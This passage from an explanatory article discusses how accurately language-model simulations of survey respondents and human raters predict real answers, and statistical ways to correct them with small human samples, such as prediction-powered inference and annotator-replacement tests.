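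On the six questions that the survey had also asked in 2023, each group's earlier percentage was a much more accurate predictor than the models, with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 13.3 for Gemini and 13.7 for EXAONE.

The models were also sensitive to the wording and order of questions. One question described short videos as an "OTT service", a term that Koreans associate with subscription streaming. When the researchers removed the term and named YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok, the share of Gemini's simulated people who watched short videos rose from 32% to 77%. In a separate experiment, shuffling the questions raised that share from 33% to 60%. The researchers did not try the new wording on real people, whose answers might also have changed. Still, a company should repeat its test with different wordings, because a good result with one wording may not hold for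 another.

Kim and Cho then tried to correct the panels. They used some of the real answers to learn how each model's error on each question varied with age and sometimes sex, subtracted that error, and checked the result against other survey respondents' answers. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for the 14 groups.

| Real people used | Corrected Gemini | Corrected EXAONE | Real answers alone | Real answers, smoothed |
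|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 80 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| About 250 | 6.8 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 6.9 |
| About 430 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 7.3 | 5.9 |
| About 860 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| 2,598 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

Smoothing pulls each group's percentage toward a general pattern across age and sex, and pulls more strongly when the group has few respondents. It uses no simulated data.

With answers from 2,598 real people, the correction reduced Gemini's error from 18.3 points to 4.9, but those answers alone gave an error of 3.6. The simulation helped when there were only about 80 real people, or about six per group, and even then it beat the smoothed estimates by only about one to two points. Gemini's advantage was gone with 430 people, and EXAONE's with 860.

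### Close enough or corrected

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways to justify using simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in one study, then use simulated answers alone in a related study. In statistical calibration, they also collect some human answers in the new study and use them to correct the simulated ones.

With the first approach, a proxy can be right about most people and still give the wrong answer to the researcher's question. Suppose half of Brazilians go to church every week, and that 60% of churchgoers and 40% of other people prefer the faith-based reply. A proxy misjudges one person in ten in each group, always by overestimating churchgoers' preference for that reply and underestimating other people's, so it estimates 70% and 30%. Its overall average of 50% is correct, but it doubles the difference between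 the groups from 20 points to 40. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which labels that were 90% accurate biased the result of a regression by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

The proxy's estimate of the difference between the two groups would be right if its average error were the same in both. But the company can only check this by asking people in both groups, and once it has asked enough of them, it may not need the proxy.

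A test can also overstate a model's accuracy if it includes only experiments that found effects, because a model that finds effects everywhere would score well. As noted earlier, models reproduce most of the main effects in published psychology experiments. But Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 experiments in which models also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human data had shown none.

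Hullman and colleagues see less risk in using uncorrected simulations for exploration. A company could write 50 comforting replies, have a model estimate which ones Brazilians would like, and show real Brazilians the five it ranks highest. If the model is wrong, the company may miss a good reply, but it won't mistake a simulated preference for a real one.

### Replacing one more rater

Companies that use a model to label comments or compare replies often want a yes-or-no answer on whether the model can replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for this that needs at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items.

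Suppose Ana, Bruno and Carla, all Brazilian, each label the same 100 comments. The test first leaves Ana out and checks, for each comment, whether her label or the model's agrees better with Bruno's and Carla's. If the two tie on 60 comments, the model does better on 18 and Ana does better on 22, then the model does at least as well as Ana on 78% of comments, and she does at least as well as the model on 82%.

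Because a model is cheaper than a person, the test allows it to be somewhat worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 10 points for crowd workers, 15 for trained raters and 20 for experts. The model's shortfall of 4 points is within all three allowances, but the test also has to rule out chance. With a standard error of about 6 points, the evidence is strong enough for the 20-point allowance but not for the 10-point one. The test then leaves out Bruno and Carla in turn and corrects for making several comparisons. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

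Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all now outdated, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed, but success depended on the task. When rating images of skin lesions, all the models that could process images passed on questions about color but did poorly on questions about shape.

A model gets the best possible score on such labels by always predicting the raters' majority verdict. Passing therefore doesn't show that the model can estimate how many people disagree with the majority. The result also depends on who the raters are. A model that passes with American raters can replace another American rater but may be wrong about Brazilians. A shared stereotype can produce agreement even when the judgments are wrong, as it did among the Democrats and Independents who judged what offends Republicans.

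*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to data in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Eighteen models were tested on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. Models passed in 35% of the model-dataset pairs tested with a standard prompt, and in 47% with the best prompt for each.

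Omar and colleagues also applied the test separately to 13 demographic groups of raters for the DICES chatbot conversations. Four models passed when the researchers drew raters from the whole pool, but only Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 passed in every group. The other three failed for Latino raters.

The researchers advise against using the test when raters' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, is below 0.2, because even random labels can pass when agreement is very low. Most of their datasets on preferences between AI outputs fell below that threshold. For such data, a developer would learn more by comparing the model's estimate of the share of people who prefer each output with the real share.

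### Subtracting the proxy's error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general way to correct a large set of predictions with a small real sample. For an average, it is the same as an older method from survey research called the difference estimator:

corrected estimate = all proxies' average + (sampled people's average − their own proxies' average)

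Suppose the company builds digital twins of 20,000 Brazilian users, and 62% of the twins prefer the faith-based reply. It then asks 200 of these users, chosen at random. Of the real people, 50% prefer the faith-based reply, while 60% of their twins do. The twins of these 200 people were 10 points too high, so the corrected estimate is

62% + (50% − 60%) = 52%

This works because the twins' bias appears twice with opposite signs. If the true share is y and the twins' average is y + b, the gap between people and their twins is −b on average, so adding that gap to the twins' average cancels the bias, however large it is.

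For the estimate to be correct on average, the 200 people must be a random sample of the population that the twins represent, and the company must not have used their answers to the question to build the twins. Even then, chance affects the gap measured in any one sample of 200.

Bad twins can make this random error larger than if the company had ignored them. The error depends on how much the difference between a person's answer and their twin's varies. With a correlation of r between the two sets of answers, the variance of that difference in this example is

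0.25 + 0.24 − 2r × 0.50 × 0.49

Here 0.25 and 0.24 are the variances of the people's and the twins' answers, and 0.50 and 0.49 are their standard deviations. At r = 0.2, the result is 0.39, compared with 0.25 for the people's answers alone, so the typical error would rise from 3.5 points to 4.4. Subtracting the full gap reduces the error only if the correlation is above about 0.5.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids this problem with a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the twins count:

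corrected estimate = sampled people's average + λ × (all twins' average − sampled people's twins' average)

With λ = 1, this is the same formula as before and gives 50% + (62% − 60%) = 52%. With λ = 0, the company ignores the twins and reports 50%. If there are many more twins than people, the variance of the estimate is approximately

(s² − 2λrst + λ²t²) / n

where s and t are the standard deviations of the people's and the twins' answers, and n is the number of people. It is smallest when λ = rs/t, and putting that value back into the formula leaves s²(1 − r²)/n. The real sample is therefore worth n/(1 − r²) people. The table applies this to the example.

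| Correlation between people and twins | Best λ | Corrected estimate | Typical error | What 200 people are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 50.4% | 3.5 points | 208 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 51.0% | 3.1 points | 267 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 51.4% | 2.5 points | 392 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 51.8% | 1.5 points | 1,053 |

Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 for their digital twins. At that correlation, 20,000 twins are worth eight extra people. Hullman and colleagues report similarly modest gains. In a study of moral dilemmas, 10,000 human decisions combined with 100,000 simulated ones were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. In two social surveys with 100 real answers, the gain was up to 14%. Both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35 under the formula.

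The gain may be larger when the company samples replies instead of people. To learn how popular faith-based replies are on average across 20,000 different prompts, it could have a model estimate the percentage for every prompt and ask Brazilians about 200 of them, chosen at random. The gain then depends on how closely the model's estimates correlate with Brazilians' answers across prompts, and a model can often predict that mentioning God will be more popular in a reply about a funeral than in one about taxes. Hullman and colleagues likewise expect correction to help more with labels for texts and images than with people's attitudes.

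A correction that is right for the whole population can be wrong for every group within it. Suppose churchgoers are half the population, and the twins' estimate is 20 points too high for them but right for everyone else. The average error is 10 points, and subtracting it leaves the estimate 10 points too high for churchgoers and 10 points too low for the others. The company could correct each group separately, but with 100 people in each, the typical sampling error for a group would be about 5 points without using the twins to reduce it.

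### Tuning a simulator with a small pilot

A company can also use a small real sample to improve the proxy itself. *Beyond the Mean: Three-Axis Fidelity for Aligning LLM-Based Survey Simulators* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 2020 survey in which 1,466 South Koreans rated the accuracy of 18 true and 18 false claims related to COVID-19. The researchers used 74 respondents as a pilot and tried to predict the ratings of the other 1,392.

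Some simulations used only a description of each person, including demographics and psychological scales. Others also used the answers of five pilot respondents. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on all 74 pilot respondents. One version wrote its answers as text, and the other had an extra layer that chose directly among the answer options.

The table shows how well each method predicted people's ability to tell true claims from false ones, measured as their average rating of true claims minus their average rating of false ones. The last column shows the distance between the simulated and real distributions of this score, where zero means they are identical.

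| Method | Correlation with individuals | Distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Description only, all claims at once | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Description only, one claim at a time | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Five examples, all claims at once | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Five examples, one claim at a time | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuned, answers as text | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuned, choosing among options | 0.37 | 0.17 |

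The best version and one of the worst both used the pilot data. Asking about one claim at a time raised the correlation from 0.12 to 0.31 without any pilot data, so a company should try simple changes to the prompt before it credits an improvement to fine-tuning. The results come from a single draw of 74 people, and another draw might have ranked the methods differently. The best version was also less accurate for some demographic groups than for others.

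Choi and colleagues also used the pilot to correct the simulated averages, with a weight as in *PPI++*. Real people gave the false claims an average rating of 2.04 on a four-point scale. The correction clearly improved the simplest method's estimate, from 1.77 to 2.12, but it moved another method's estimate from 2.02 to 2.11, further from the real average. All four prompt-based methods ended up at 2.11 or 2.12, presumably because the 74 pilot respondents happened to rate the false claims slightly higher than the rest did. Correcting a good simulation with a small sample can replace a small bias with the sample's random error.

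The correction failed for the fine-tuned models because they had trained on the same 74 people. A model that has memorized the pilot's answers shows no gap between its predictions and those answers, even if its predictions are wrong for everyone else. The fine-tuned model that wrote its answers as text estimated 1.57 before the correction and 1.58 after it.

The simplest remedy is to train on half of the pilot and measure the error on the other half, but this wastes data. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead trains several models, each on a different part of the sample, and measures each one's error on the people left out of its training data. In its experiments, this gave narrower confidence intervals than a single split.

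Data from elsewhere is a weaker substitute for a pilot. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write profiles based on real people's film reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. They then used the profiles to simulate demographic groups in five American surveys. The profiles rarely beat a prompt that gave a single fact, such as "You are Male". On the General Social Survey, the one-fact prompt assigned about 15% of respondents to the wrong answer, compared with 16% to 19% for the profiles.

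One reason was that the model often guessed a person's demographics incorrectly, which put profiles in the wrong groups. Accuracy improved when the researchers supplied the correct demographics. Profiles based on answers to some of the target survey's questions were best at predicting answers to the rest, with especially large gains for small groups. A company with room for only a few questions in a Brazilian survey might therefore use those answers to predict others, as long as it checks some of the predictions.

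### Groups that nobody can reach

When no member of a group can answer, the company cannot test its proxy on that group or measure the proxy's error in order to subtract it. It can still test its method on groups it can reach, by predicting each group's answers from those of the other groups and comparing the predictions with the group's actual answers.

Kim and Cho left out one of their 14 age and sex groups at a time and learned the correction from the other 13. The average error for the missing group was 6.2 points for Gemini and 5.7 for EXAONE, compared with 8.6 for a regression that used only the other groups' real answers. But the teenage groups were badly matched, because all the simulated teenagers were 19 while the real ones were 10 to 19. Without these groups, EXAONE's error was still lower than the regression's (4.8 points compared with 6.1), but Gemini's was higher (6.7 compared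 with 6.2). The test therefore supports using EXAONE for a missing group, but not Gemini.

Even within one population, a proxy's errors may change from one year to the next. When Kim and Cho applied a correction learned from the 2024 survey to simulated answers for 2025, the average errors were 12.0 points for Gemini and 13.1 for EXAONE. Using the real 2024 answers to predict 2025 would have given an average error of 6.7 points. Digital habits were changing fast (the share of Koreans who had used generative AI rose from 14% to 32% in a year), so a correction might last longer for more stable preferences.

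Suppose the company wants to know what people in remote Brazilian villages would prefer, and no survey reaches them. Its proxy estimates that 80% would choose the faith-based reply. In rehearsals with ten groups that the company can reach, the proxy's errors ranged from 5 points too low to 25 points too high. If its error for the villagers is within that range, the true share is between 55% and 85%, so most of them prefer the faith-based reply. This conclusion would be wrong only if the proxy's estimate were at least 30 points too high.

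No amount of data from the ten groups can rule that out. The villagers may be hard to predict for the same reason they are hard to survey. If they are rarely online, for instance, a language model has probably read little that they wrote. The company has to assume that the error carries over, and can only argue that this is plausible.

A few answers from the group would be much better than none. If half of the villagers preferred the faith-based reply, ten randomly chosen villagers would give an estimate with a typical error of 16 points, enough to cast serious doubt on a figure of 80%. If the company can reach only villagers who own phones, it can give more weight to those who resemble the people it missed. Hullman and colleagues describe a method that combines such weighting with corrected predictions. The method remains valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right,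 but it can't correct for differences that nobody has recorded.

The studies of surrogates also used hypothetical situations and people who could still answer for themselves. Applying their results to a patient in a coma assumes that relatives would make similar errors about her. For people not yet born, the nearest equivalent test may be to predict today's preferences using only what people knew decades ago.
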